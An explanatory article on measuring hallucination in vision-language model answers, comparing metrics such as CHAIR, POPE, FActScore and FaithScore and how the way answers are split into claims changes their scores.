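# Measuring hallucination claim by claim in the answers of vision-language models

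## What is a hallucination in an answer about an image?

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes an image and text as input and writes text in return. When a user asks it to describe a photograph or explain a scene, the model answers in prose of any length, often mixing correct statements with invented ones. To compute a claim-by-claim faithfulness score, an automatic system divides the answer into small statements, checks each one against the image and reports the share that are correct.

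*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes how developers usually build these systems. A vision encoder turns the image into numerical features, a large language model produces the text, and an alignment network connects the two. Developers first train the encoder on images and the language model on text, then align them on captioned images and fine-tune the whole system on instructions paired with pictures. Through this training, the model learns strong expectations about which objects tend to appear, and these can lead it to mention objects that are not in the picture. In four models from 2023, roughly half of the hallucinated objects were among the ten most common objects in MSCOCO, a public collection of labelled photographs that supplied much of the instruction data.

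A photograph shows a man in a red jacket standing beside a bicycle while a dog sleeps on the pavement near him. A user asks what is going on, and the model writes: "A man in a green jacket stands beside a bicycle, and a dog is asleep under the bench. He is probably on his way to work." The man, the bicycle and the sleeping dog are in the photograph, but the jacket is the wrong colour and there is no bench. The last sentence is an inference that nothing visible confirms or rules out.

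A hallucination is content in an answer that the image contradicts or does not support. Faithfulness, the opposite quality, is agreement between what the answer says about the image and what the image shows. The green jacket and the bench are hallucinations on any reading of this definition. The trip to work is harder to classify because researchers use different rules for what counts as unsupported. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), a benchmark of human-written hallucinations, instructs annotators to highlight the word "Mexican" in "This restaurant serves Mexican food" unless visible food or another clue in the image supports it. *FAITHSCORE* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2023) separates descriptive sub-sentences, which report what is visible, from analytical ones, which interpret it or add outside knowledge, and checks only the descriptive ones. *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and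 colleagues, 2026) lets annotators label a sentence "unknown" when an object is too small to recognise or when the sentence concerns a smell or the wind, and excludes those sentences from the evaluation. The guess about the man's commute could therefore lower a model's score under one rule and have no effect under another, so two published hallucination rates may not measure quite the same thing.

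Research on text summaries has terms for the two halves of the definition, but they are used differently for image captions. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, call a hallucination intrinsic when it misrepresents material from the source document and extrinsic when it adds material that the source does not contain. For image captions, the *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls an object an intrinsic hallucination if it is wrong or definitely absent, and an extrinsic one if nobody can verify its existence from the image. The bench would be extrinsic by the first definition and intrinsic by the second, so "contradicted" and "unsupported" are safer terms.

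### Truth about the world, and the model's own reasoning

An answer can be unfaithful and still true. One of the summarization systems that Maynez and colleagues examined dated a London mayoral election to 2016. The year was correct but did not appear in the news article. They call this a factual hallucination and argue that such additions are acceptable when they make a better summary. But more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their study were wrong, which is a reason for caution.

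*A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) applies the same division to images. If a model describes apples as peaches, it commits a faithfulness error, because the answer conflicts with the picture. If it mistakes the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids, the survey counts this as a factuality error, because the answer conflicts with established knowledge. The division is not sharp, since the second answer arguably conflicts with the picture too, though a checker needs some knowledge of the world to notice.

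Altered images show the difference between the two standards more convincingly. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a third leg to birds and a fourth stripe to a logo resembling that of Adidas, then asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, to count the legs or stripes. All five scored 100% on the unaltered images but averaged 17.05% on the altered ones, where about three quarters of the answers were the familiar number that the researchers had predicted. The answer "two legs" is true of chickens in general but false of a chicken shown with three. Blanking out the background raised accuracy by 21 points, which suggests that an object's surroundings help trigger the familiar answer. *CounterCount* (2026) continues this line of work with features such as ears and wheels, using images in which the number differs from what is commonly known.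 In all these cases, a faithfulness score has to be based on the image.

The word "faithfulness" also has an unrelated meaning in research on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines it as the extent to which the written steps correspond to the process that produced the answer. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, tested this on models that zoom in on parts of a picture as they reason. Replacing the zoomed-in crop with one from the wrong place hardly changed accuracy, whereas planting mistakes in the written reasoning changed it a good deal, so the answers depended little on the visual steps. A description could be correct and still fail such a test.

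In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) combine the two meanings of faithfulness. They divide a reasoning chain into steps that report perception and steps that reason from it, then check the perception steps against the image. They note that a model can reach a correct answer through false visual steps. Their check measures agreement with the image, which is the sense of faithfulness that matters for the scores described below.

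### Kinds of error and units of counting

Early work looked almost only at objects. Newer annotation schemes are finer, but they divide errors in different ways. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026), which reports on a shared competition in hallucination detection, uses five categories: invention, mischaracterization, misread text, miscounting and other errors. Chen and colleagues instead sort errors by how much of the scene they involve.

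| Kind of error | Example | Category in *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* | Level in Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented object | a bench where there is none | invention | object |
| Misidentified object | a taxi described as a bus | mischaracterization | object |
| Attribute | a red jacket described as green | mischaracterization | attribute |
| Count | two dogs where there is one | miscounting | object |
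| Relation | "to the right of" for something on the left | mischaracterization | scene |
| Text in the image | a "STOP" sign read as "SHOP" | OCR problem | no level of its own |

Borderline cases need rules. Under the guidelines in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, a number misread from a sign is an error in optical character recognition (OCR), the reading of text in images, and not a counting error. *HalluScope* (2026) adds to these perceptual errors a second family that involves inference beyond what is directly visible: faulty arithmetic, wrong causal links and misunderstood questions. Saito and colleagues had people check captions from a range of models sentence by sentence, and found that wrong attributes were the most common type of error for many of the models. A metric that checks only for objects absent from the image would miss these attribute errors.

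The measured rate of hallucination in the example answer depends on the unit of counting. If the unit is the whole answer, one out of one contains a hallucination. If it is the sentence, one out of two does, provided the guess about work counts as harmless. A claim is the smallest statement that an annotator can check on its own, and the first sentence contains about nine: there is a man, he wears a jacket, the jacket is green, there is a bicycle, he stands beside it, there is a dog, the dog is asleep, there is a bench, the dog is under it. Six of the nine are true. If the unit is the word, an annotator might mark "green" and "under the bench", which is four words out of 26.

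Labelling an answer in coarse units loses information. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT's sentences held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. But finer units take more work to label and lead to more disagreement. Saito and colleagues chose the sentence as their main unit partly because people's judgements about the exact words at fault are more subjective. For example, one annotator marks "bench" and another marks "under the bench". By their count, OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinated in 6.5% of its sentences and the older captioner ShareGPT in 26.6%. Those figures don't show how many errors each faulty sentence contained.

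### Word overlap and its limits

For years researchers evaluated image captions by comparing them with captions that people had written for the same image. Metrics that do this are called reference-based, while reference-free metrics score the text from the image alone. Among the standard reference-based metrics, BLEU measures how many of a caption's short word sequences also occur in the references, and ROUGE emphasizes how much of the references the caption covers. METEOR aligns individual words, CIDEr gives more weight to distinctive phrases, and SPICE converts the references into a graph of objects, attributes and relations before comparing.

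Scores that compare a caption with human-written ones can miss a hallucination. If a human wrote "A man in a red jacket stands beside a bicycle", a caption with "green" in place of "red" still matches nine of the ten words. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) compares two systems' captions for a photo of a woman on the phone. One system wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", although there was no bench, and the other wrote much the same without the bench. The first caption got a CIDEr score of 0.87 and the second 0.54. Across three captioning models, the correlation between the absence of hallucinated objects and the scores from CIDEr, METEOR and SPICE ran from about 0.17 to 0.32. Training a model to raise such a score can also increase hallucination. When developers trained one captioner, TopDown, directly on CIDEr,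 its CIDEr score rose from 107.6 to 117.2, and the share of its captions with a hallucinated object rose from 8.4% to 13.6%.

Overlap metrics can detect a false noun if enough people have described the picture. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) used a dataset in which someone had swapped a single noun in a correct caption, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle", and measured how often each metric scored the correct version higher. Guessing would give 50%. BLEU-4, which compares sequences of up to four words, reached 66.5% with one human reference and 82.6% with four, and CIDEr reached 90.6% with four. But collecting four descriptions per image is expensive, and for a long answer to an open question it is not obvious what the references should contain.

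CLIPScore itself was an early reference-free alternative. CLIP is a model trained on 400 million captioned images to place matching pictures and texts close together in a space of vectors. For an image vector *v* and a caption vector *c*, the score is

$$\text{CLIPScore}(c, v) = 2.5 \cdot \max(\cos(c, v), 0)$$

where the cosine measures how nearly the two vectors point the same way and the factor 2.5 merely stretches the result to a convenient range. With no references at all it picked the correct caption 87.2% of the time. What it cannot provide is a diagnosis. The example answer would receive a single number for its overall fit to the photo, with no hint that the trouble lies in a jacket and a bench.

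### CHAIR: counting absent objects

Rohrbach and colleagues proposed to count the errors directly. Their metric, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), works from a fixed list of 80 kinds of object that MSCOCO annotators had outlined in the photographs. A program splits the caption into words, reduces plurals to singulars and uses a list of synonyms to map words to objects, so that "player" becomes "person". It then compares the result with the objects known to be in the image, taken from both the outlines and the human captions. Both sources are necessary, because people leave things out of captions and because the outlines cover "dining table" but no other tables. CHAIR comes in two versions, and for both lower is better:

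$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{number of mentioned objects that are not in the image}}{\text{number of mentioned objects}}$$

$$\text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{number of sentences that name at least one absent object}}{\text{number of sentences}}$$

The example answer mentions four objects on the list: person, bicycle, dog and bench. Only the bench is absent from the image, so CHAIR<sub>i</sub> is 1/4, or 0.25. One of the two sentences mentions the bench, so CHAIR<sub>s</sub> is 1/2, or 0.5. (Li and colleagues count whole captions instead of sentences in the second formula, which gives this answer a value of 1.) The green jacket affects neither number because jackets are not on the list, and CHAIR does not measure colour.

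CHAIR suited the one-sentence captions of 2018 but works badly on longer answers. *THRONE* (Kaul, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of its errors. Its word matching counts "toilet seat" as a chair, and when a model remarks that a fruit display looks inviting to shoppers, it records a hallucinated person. A model can also get a perfect score by naming one object correctly in the whole test and otherwise answering "A natural scene". Li and colleagues found that the results were also unstable when they gave the same models two nearly synonymous instructions, one asking for a short caption and the other for a brief description. For LLaVA, the share of captions with a hallucinated object rose from 32.7% with the first instruction to 62.7% with the second, which also produced longer captions. Some models changed places in the ranking.

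### POPE: asking instead of reading

Li and colleagues responded by dropping the caption. In their test, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), the model answers yes or no to questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" The common version uses 500 MSCOCO images with six questions each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are not. The absent objects are drawn at random, from the most frequent objects in the collection, or from the objects that most often appear alongside those in the picture. The last method is meant to be the hardest, since a model may guess that a picture with a monitor also contains a keyboard.

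POPE reports precision and recall. Precision is the share of a model's claims that are true, and recall is the share of the claims it should have made that it did make. In POPE, precision is the fraction of "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the fraction of present objects that got a "yes". The early LLaVA shows why both are needed. When the absent objects were drawn at random, it answered "yes" to 95% of the questions. Its recall was 99.8%, but its precision was 52.3%, barely better than that of a model that always answers "yes".

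Yes-or-no answers are easy to score, and POPE became a standard benchmark. However, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, re-examined all 500 images and found that 9.3% of the questions with the official answer "yes" were mislabelled and another 13.8% were ambiguous, for example because it was unclear whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. They ranked 17 models by F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over POPE's three versions. InternVL2.5-26B ranked first under the old labels and tenth under the corrected ones. Many models already scored above 90% on both the "yes" and the "no" questions, so small labelling errors were enough to reorder them.

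POPE's deeper limitation is that it never scores a free answer. Kaul and colleagues show a model that answers no when asked whether a picture contains apples or oranges, then includes both in its description of the same picture. They found that hallucination in yes-or-no answers and hallucination in free descriptions were often anti-correlated, so progress on one could accompany decline on the other. Their own benchmark scores descriptions, using a language model to judge, for every object on a list, whether the text implies that the object is in the image. This halved the misjudgements of CHAIR, and objects mentioned only hypothetically, such as the shoppers, no longer count. However, the benchmark still tests only for objects, so it would miss an error in the colour of the jacket.

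### FActScore, and why images need more

The idea that opened the way to checking everything in an answer came from text. Min and colleagues wanted to know how much of a biography written by a language model was true. They broke each biography into atomic facts, short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and checked every one against Wikipedia. For an answer *y* with the set of atomic facts *A<sub>y</sub>* and a knowledge source *C*, the score is

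$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the source supports the fact and 0 if it does not. A model's FActScore is the average of *f* over the prompts it answers. InstructGPT scored 42%, ChatGPT 58% and PerplexityAI, which had a search engine, 71%. The checking was first done by people at about four dollars per biography, and Min and colleagues then built an automatic version that came within two percentage points of the human figures.

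Two choices in FActScore's design matter for images. First, it measures support from a named source rather than truth in general, which is the same standard as faithfulness. With the photograph as the source, the nine claims from the example score 6/9, or 0.67, and the green jacket now counts. Second, it measures only precision, so a model that says little or declines hard questions can score well. If the photo also showed a car about to hit the bicycle, leaving out the car would not lower an answer's score.

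Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the formula: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact has equal weight, and the pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap. The third probably holds better for a single photograph than for Wikipedia. The first is more doubtful, because Neuhaus and Hein could not settle 13.8% of the "yes" cases even when the question was simply whether an object is present. The second is awkward too, because a wrong shade of green counts as much as an invented person.

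FActScore's method needs changes before it can check claims against an image instead of Wikipedia. A text checker compares a claim with a retrieved passage, but checking a claim about an image requires a model that can examine the image, and that model may make visual mistakes of its own. The answers also differ. Min and colleagues chose biographies because nearly everything in them is specific and checkable, whereas an answer to an open question about a photo mixes descriptions of what is visible with the model's interpretation, as in the example of the man's trip to work. FaithScore, which Jing and colleagues based on FActScore, therefore sets aside the analytical parts of an answer, extracts claims from the rest, and uses a visual model to check those claims against the image.

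## How does FaithScore score an answer?

Jing and colleagues released FaithScore in November 2023 and published a revised version a year later in the proceedings of EMNLP, a conference on language technology. The metric is reference-free, meaning it needs only an answer and the image the answer describes. It returns a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means that every claim it checked agrees with the image.

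FaithScore runs three modules in sequence. The recognizer finds the descriptive text, the decomposer writes the claims, and the verifier checks them. In the main version, ChatGPT is both the recognizer and the decomposer, and LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, is the verifier.

### From an answer to a list of checked claims

The recognizer splits the answer into sub-sentences, roughly at the punctuation marks, and labels each one "descriptive" or "analytical". ChatGPT does this from a prompt that contains instructions and some worked examples. In one sample from Jing and colleagues, "The image features a white bird" is descriptive and "which is likely a swan" is analytical. A longer sample, about a boy on a skateboard, has nine sub-sentences. Five are descriptive and cover the boy, his clothes, the ramp and the sidewalk. The other four are analytical and include a remark that people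 often skateboard on sidewalks, a guess that the boy is practising or having fun, and comments on his determination and the thrill of the sport. One of the descriptive sub-sentences has a comma in the middle, so the recognizer does not split at every punctuation mark.

The decomposer receives only the descriptive sub-sentences and writes claims in five categories: entity, relation, color, count and other. An entity claim states that something exists ("There is a car"), and a relation claim states how things are related ("The man is standing on the back of a car"). The "other" category covers any remaining attributes, such as the height of a building. ChatGPT sometimes repeats a claim or leaves one out, and these errors affect the score.

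The verifier then checks each claim separately against the image. Jing and colleagues tried seven models as the verifier. Most were given the claim and asked, "Is this statement right according to the image? Please output yes or no." A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0. One model, a version of OFA trained to decide whether an image makes a statement true, could also answer "neutral". Jing and colleagues treated "neutral" as a hallucination, so with that verifier, a claim that the image neither supports nor contradicts counts the same as one that it contradicts. LLaVA-1.5 was the most accurate of the seven, but it misjudged about 15% of claims.

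Jing and colleagues define FaithScore as a function of the answer, the question and the image, but none of its three steps uses the question, and their published code takes only answers and images as input. If a user asks what color the man's jacket is and the model replies, "There is a dog," the reply scores 1 as long as the image contains a dog. FaithScore measures whether a description is true of the image, and a separate test is needed to measure whether it is useful to the person who asked.

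### The formula, and fifteen claims about a dirt road

For an answer with *N* claims, counted across all five categories, the score is

$$\hat{s} = \frac{w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_N v_N}{N}$$

Here *v<sub>k</sub>* is the verdict on claim number *k*: 1 if the verifier finds that the image supports the claim and 0 if it does not. The weight *w<sub>k</sub>* can make some claims count more than others, but Jing and colleagues set every weight to 1. The score is then the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims, regardless of category. FActScore computes the same fraction but checks claims against Wikipedia instead of an image.

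The denominator is the number of claims, not the sum of their weights. If entity claims had a weight of 2 and all others a weight of 1, an answer with no errors would therefore score more than 1. Anyone using other weights would need to make them average 1 within each answer or divide by the sum of the weights instead.

Jing and colleagues illustrate the calculation with an answer about a country scene. The model had to explain the picture in great detail, and it described people walking down a dirt road, one person on a motorcycle, several parked cars and some scattered trees. It added that the cars were "likely" the property of the people on the road, and that the trees were "adding to the natural setting". The decomposer produced 15 claims. Under the definitions above they fall into three of the five categories:

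| Category | Claims | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | there is a dirt road; a rural area; a group of people; a person; a motorcycle; others; cars; trees | 8 |
| Relation | people are walking down the road; the road is in a rural area; the person is riding the motorcycle; others are walking alongside the road | 4 |
| Other | others are walking; the cars are parked; the trees are scattered | 3 |
| Color, count | none | 0 |

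The answer scores 80%, which means that 12 of its 15 claims passed and three failed. The guess about who owns the cars and the remark about the natural setting did not become claims, so they could not affect the score.

The score also depends on how much the claims overlap. Three of the 15 claims in the list concern walking. If the people in the photo had been standing still and everything else had been right, that one mistake would have made three claims false and lowered the score to 80%, the same as three unrelated errors. Eight of the claims only assert that something exists, and some of those are hard to get wrong if the others are true. For example, a picture that contains a group of people must contain a person. Because all claims have equal weight, an object that the decomposer mentions in four claims has four times as much influence on the score as an object it mentions in one.

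Two other worked examples in the paper show how FaithScore can differ from CLIPScore, which measures the fit between an image and a text as a single number. An answer about a cluttered desk yields 14 claims and a FaithScore of 86%, which means that two claims failed. A one-sentence answer about a beach umbrella yields three claims, all correct, for a score of 100%. CLIPScore ranks the desk answer higher, at 0.37 compared with 0.34 for the umbrella answer. Two examples prove little about either metric in general, but with FaithScore a developer can look up which two claims about the desk failed, while CLIPScore gives only the overall number.

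Because the verifier judges each claim separately, its verdicts can also contradict one another. It might reject "there is a bench" and then accept "the dog is under the bench". In FActScore, human annotators could mark a claim as irrelevant if it depended on an earlier unsupported claim, and Min and colleagues counted such claims against the score. FaithScore has no equivalent. Jing, Lai and colleagues (2025) include one in *FIFA*, a later metric for video that shares two researchers with FaithScore. They use a language model to record which claims presuppose which, and a claim earns its point only if the claims it presupposes have passed as well, so if "there is a bench" is rejected, "the dog is under the bench" earns no point either.

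### Scoring by sub-sentence instead

Jing and colleagues also define a sentence-level score:

$$\hat{s}_s = 1 - \frac{S_h}{S}$$

where *S* is the number of descriptive sub-sentences in the answer and *S<sub>h</sub>* is the number of those that contain a hallucination. One false claim is enough to spoil a sub-sentence, however many true claims it also contains.

The two scores can rank answers differently. The photograph in the earlier example shows a man in a red jacket beside a bicycle, with a dog asleep on the pavement. The first answer was "A man in a green jacket stands beside a bicycle, and a dog is asleep under the bench", followed by the guess about his way to work. A second model might write, "A man in a red jacket stands beside a bicycle, a dog is asleep, and a black cat sits under a bench." This second answer contains 11 claims: five about the man, his jacket and the bicycle, two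 about the dog, and four about the cat and the bench. The last four are false because the photograph shows no cat or bench.

| | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 6 of 9 | 7 of 11 |
| Claim-level score | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Descriptive sub-sentences without an error | 0 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Sentence-level score | 0.00 | 0.67 |

The first answer scores slightly better when claims are counted, but it gets the worst possible score when sub-sentences are counted, because each of its sub-sentences contains an error. The second answer's hallucinations are all in one sub-sentence. Which score is more useful depends on what a reader does with the answer. Someone who deletes every sub-sentence that contains an error would keep none of the first answer and most of the second.

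Punctuation also affects the sentence-level score. If the second model had joined its three statements with "and" and no commas, a recognizer that splits at punctuation would produce one sub-sentence containing an error, and the score would fall from 0.67 to 0. The claims and the claim-level score would stay the same.

In real results, too, either score can be the higher one. In the first version of the paper, Jing and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5 scored 0.86 by claims and 0.77 by sub-sentences on their main test set, while the weaker MiniGPT-4 scored 0.57 and 0.65. MiniGPT-4's errors must have been bunched together in the same sub-sentences. The published figures for two other models conflict. The paper gives LLaVA 0.70 and mPLUG-Owl 0.73 by sub-sentences, but the leaderboard on the code page reverses the two numbers. LLaVA clearly leads by claims, but because of this conflict it is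 uncertain whether scoring by sub-sentences puts mPLUG-Owl ahead.

### Why analytical text is left out

People ask vision-language models to do more than list what is in an image. One of the paper's examples asks what is unusual about a picture of a man ironing clothes on the back of a car. A sensible answer has to mention that people usually iron indoors. That is true and central to the answer, but nothing in the photo supports it. A verifier checking the sentence against the image could reasonably reject it, which would lower the model's score for a good answer.

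In the 180 answers that Jing and colleagues had people annotate, nearly half of all sub-sentences were analytical. Few were analytical when the question asked for a detailed description, but most were when the question was complex and called for reasoning. A FaithScore for an answer to a complex question is therefore based on a minority of what the model wrote.

Counting analytical text as correct would also have a drawback. In *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2024) had annotators mark segments of 16,000 image descriptions as accurate, inaccurate or analysis, with "unsure" as a last resort. When they merged analysis into the accurate class and trained a classifier on the result, it gave analysis very high scores and so favoured descriptions with more interpretation. They suspected that harmless interpretation is easier to recognize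 than a correct factual description. Under such a scheme, a model could improve its score by commenting on the atmosphere. Leaving analytical text out of both the numerator and the denominator removes that incentive.

FaithScore also does not penalize wrong inferences. If the man in the red jacket is plainly wearing pyjamas, "He is probably on his way to work" is a poor inference, but FaithScore ignores it. Gunjal and colleagues avoided this problem by telling annotators to mark implausible analyses as inaccurate. In the instructions for their own annotators, Jing and colleagues explain that some content absent from the image is not a hallucination because it is a reasonable analysis in context. But their procedure has no step for deciding whether an analysis is reasonable. Once an annotator ticks "analytical", the remaining steps do not apply.

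Hedging has a similar effect. "The image features a swan" produces a claim that fails if the bird is a goose. "The image features a white bird, which is likely a swan" produces only claims about a white bird, so the same mistake does not change the score. This is fair to some extent, because "likely" tells the reader that the model is unsure. But two models that misidentify objects equally often could get different scores because one writes "likely" and "appears to" more often.

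Analytical sub-sentences can also mention objects that no claim covers. The answer about the cluttered desk includes speculation that "the person using the desk" is reading or studying, but none of its 14 claims mentions a person. If the photo shows no one, the answer loses no points for the invented person.

### How reliable is the split?

To test the recognizer, Jing and colleagues used the 180 answers, which came from the models LLaVA and InstructBLIP. Three annotators labelled the 1,382 sub-sentences in these answers, and the majority label counted as correct. The annotators agreed fairly well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.76 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The language models then labelled the same sub-sentences.

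| Recognizer | LLaVA answers | InstructBLIP answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 89.8% | 91.6% | 90.7% |
| LLaMA-7B, sub-sentence alone | 68.0% | 71.4% | 69.8% |
| LLaMA-7B, with surrounding text | 72.8% | 66.8% | 69.7% |

Since the two labels are almost equally common, a program that labeled everything descriptive would be right a little more than half the time. LLaMA-7B, a small open model, does modestly better. Showing it the surrounding text improved its accuracy on one model's answers and reduced it on the other's. ChatGPT is much better at 90.7%, but it still gets about 128 labels wrong, or roughly 0.7 per answer.

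If ChatGPT labels a descriptive sub-sentence as analytical, all its claims are left out, and the score rises if those claims were worse than the rest or falls if they were better. If it labels an analytical sub-sentence as descriptive, the decomposer writes claims that the image may not be able to support, such as "the bird is a swan", and the score will usually drop. The overall accuracy figure does not separate these two kinds of mistake. Answers with a lot of interpretation give the recognizer more chances to make the second kind, so the errors may not cancel out when people compare models.

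The published code lets users replace ChatGPT with LLaMA 2 7B in this step and choose among verifiers. Using LLaMA saves some fees, but if the newer LLaMA does no better than its predecessor, it will mislabel about three in ten sub-sentences. Two papers that report a "FaithScore" may have used different recognizers and verifiers, so their numbers are comparable only if the settings match.

Researchers who want to reuse the human labels should check the coding first, because the documentation's definitions conflict with its only example. According to the documentation, a 1 means "analytical" for a sub-sentence and "hallucinated" for a claim. But the example has a 1 beside two sub-sentences about a skateboarder that the paper labels descriptive. It also has a 1 beside the claims "There is a skateboard" and "There is a skateboarder", and a 0 beside the claim that the skateboarder is standing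 on a skateboard. If 1 meant hallucinated, the last claim would be correct even though the image contained neither a skateboarder nor a skateboard. The labels make sense only if 1 means "descriptive" for sub-sentences and "supported" for claims.

A separate recognizer may not be necessary. In FIFA, Jing and colleagues dropped this step and told the language model that extracts the claims to skip anything non-descriptive. For text written about videos, about 95% of the resulting questions matched facts that human annotators had written down, and the questions covered about 95% of those facts. These results are encouraging, but the test does not separately measure how well the model distinguishes descriptive from analytical content, and FIFA still does not score reasoning.

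### Cases the definition leaves open

An answer may have no descriptive content. If a user asks why the man is there and the model replies only "He is probably on his way to work", the recognizer passes nothing to the decomposer, and both formulas become zero divided by zero. In the first version of the paper, Jing and colleagues note that any one of the five categories may be empty, for instance when an answer mentions no colors. They give no rule for when all five are empty.

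The rule for scoring answers that contain no descriptions can change a model's average. Suppose a model gives ten answers, of which eight contain descriptions and average 0.80, and two are pure interpretation. Leaving out those two gives the model 0.80, counting them as faultless gives it 0.84, and counting them as failures gives it 0.64. FActScore averages only over answered prompts, and the same convention would be natural here, provided that the number of omitted answers is reported with the score. The choice is most likely to matter for complex questions, because so much of the text in their answers is analytical.

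The sentence-level score counts the sub-sentences that contain a hallucination, so a program computing it has to know which sub-sentence each false claim came from. But the formula for the decomposer takes all the descriptive sub-sentences together and returns claims grouped by category. If two sub-sentences both mention a bench that isn't in the image and the decomposer writes "There is a bench" once, the definition does not determine whether to count one sub-sentence or both. The annotation interface shows claims under their sub-sentences, so the human labels don't have this ambiguity. An automatic version needs the same link, for example by decomposing one sub-sentence at a time.

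### Time and cost

FaithScore takes about 4 seconds on average to score a long answer, according to Jing and colleagues, compared with 212 seconds for a human annotator. The human time includes labelling sub-sentences, correcting the claims and checking them against the image. It would have been higher if the annotators hadn't started from claims written by ChatGPT.

Jing and colleagues estimate that FaithScore saves about $1.20 per answer compared with human annotation. Their annotators earned $15 to $20 an hour, and 212 seconds at the top rate comes to $1.18, so the estimate seems to cover only wages and leave out the cost of running ChatGPT and a verifier on a graphics processor. Their main test set has 1,000 images with three prompts each. At these speeds, one person would need about 177 hours to score one model's 3,000 answers. FaithScore would need a little over three hours, or less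 if the verifier checks several claims in parallel, though BLEU and ROUGE are faster than FaithScore.

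## How should an answer be divided into claims?

The denominator of a claim-level score is the number of claims, so two scoring systems that split the same answer into claims differently can give it different scores, even if they agree about everything the image shows.

Suppose a photograph shows a black cat on a red sofa and a model writes, "A black dog sits on a red sofa." A decomposer could divide this sentence into five claims: there is a dog, the dog is black, there is a sofa, the sofa is red, and the dog sits on the sofa. The claims that there is a sofa and that it is red are true. A strict verifier would mark the other three false because the photograph contains no dog. A lenient verifier might accept the claims about the dog's color and position by taking "the dog" to mean the animal on the sofa. Another system might drop those two claims because there is no dog to describe, and a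 third might leave the sentence whole and reject it.

| How the system treats the sentence | True claims | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One claim, the whole sentence | 0 of 1 | 0.00 |
| Five claims, those about the missing dog count as false | 2 of 5 | 0.40 |
| Five claims, those that depend on the missing dog are skipped | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| Five claims, the verifier takes "the dog" to mean the cat | 4 of 5 | 0.80 |

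The model made one mistake, and its score can be anything from 0 to 0.80.

### Short facts, longer claims and scene graphs

FaithScore divides answers into small claims. Jing and colleagues told their annotators that a color claim may cover only one kind of entity and a relation claim only two. The examples in the decomposer's prompt also repeat the noun in each claim. For a red velvet couch with a cat lying on it, the prompt lists a couch, a cat, a cat lying on a couch, a red couch and a velvet couch. "There is a red couch" is not quite minimal, because it asserts both an object and a color. But this wording is useful because "There is a black dog" is plainly false of a photograph that contains only a cat, while a verifier given "The dog is black" might look at the cat and agree. ChatGPT does not always follow this format, and in one published example it wrote "The suitcases are black."

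*Atomic Visual Entailment* (Vethiappan, Soydaner and Wijnholds, 2026) divides sentences into larger claims. Its decomposer writes the fewest claims that cover a sentence, replaces unclear pronouns with nouns, and keeps a subject, its verb and its object or location together when they form one event. The sentence about the dog might well remain a single claim under these rules. In the paper's test data, 63.6% of the sentences produced one claim and 31.8% produced two.

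A scene graph represents a description as a network in which objects are the nodes, attributes attach to objects, and relations link one object to another. The sentence about the dog has two objects, two attributes and one relation, the same five pieces of information as before. The graph also records that "black" belongs to the dog and that "sits on" depends on both the dog and the sofa, connections that a flat list of claims loses.

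Building the graph introduces errors. *FACTUAL* (2023), a benchmark for turning text into scene graphs, describes parsers that turn "without leaves" into an object called "leaves". That mistake would lower a model's hallucination score for inventing leaves when it had correctly said there were none. Graphs of images also contain errors. A quality check in *FG-GraphBench* (2026), which uses automatically built graphs to test fine-grained visual understanding, found that 88.0% to 90.4% of entities were accurate, depending on the dataset, but only 83.4% to 86.0% of relations.

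### When one claim depends on another

The best-developed treatment of dependence between claims comes from research on image generation, where a system draws a picture from a prompt and a metric checks the picture against the prompt. Such metrics turn the prompt into questions and have a visual question-answering model answer them from the picture. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that these models contradict themselves. For the same picture, a model answered no to "is there a car?" and yes to "is the car playing soccer?"

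Their solution is named after the philosopher Donald Davidson, whose work on meaning inspired it. A language model first lists the contents of the prompt as short tuples. For the sofa sentence, these are (dog), (sofa), (dog, black), (sofa, red) and (sits on, dog, sofa). It then writes a yes-or-no question for each tuple. Finally, it records each question's parents, which are the questions that must have the answer yes for that question to make sense. "Is the dog black?" has one parent, and "Is the dog sitting on the sofa?" has two.

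Cho and colleagues compared three ways of scoring a question when the answer to its parent question was no: count it as a no too, drop it, or ignore the dependence and use the model's answer. With their best answering model, PaLI, the choice hardly affected how well the scores tracked people's ratings of whole pictures on a five-point scale, with rank correlations of 0.571, 0.561 and 0.570. It had a much larger effect on individual questions. PaLI agreed with people on 73.8% of questions when a no carried over to the dependent questions, 71.4% when those questions were dropped, and 65.2% when the dependence was ignored. Part of that gain may come from the labelling procedure, which had people mark a question about a missing object's color as invalid. Still, a developer who wants to know which details are wrong has more reason to model dependence than one who only wants to rank systems.

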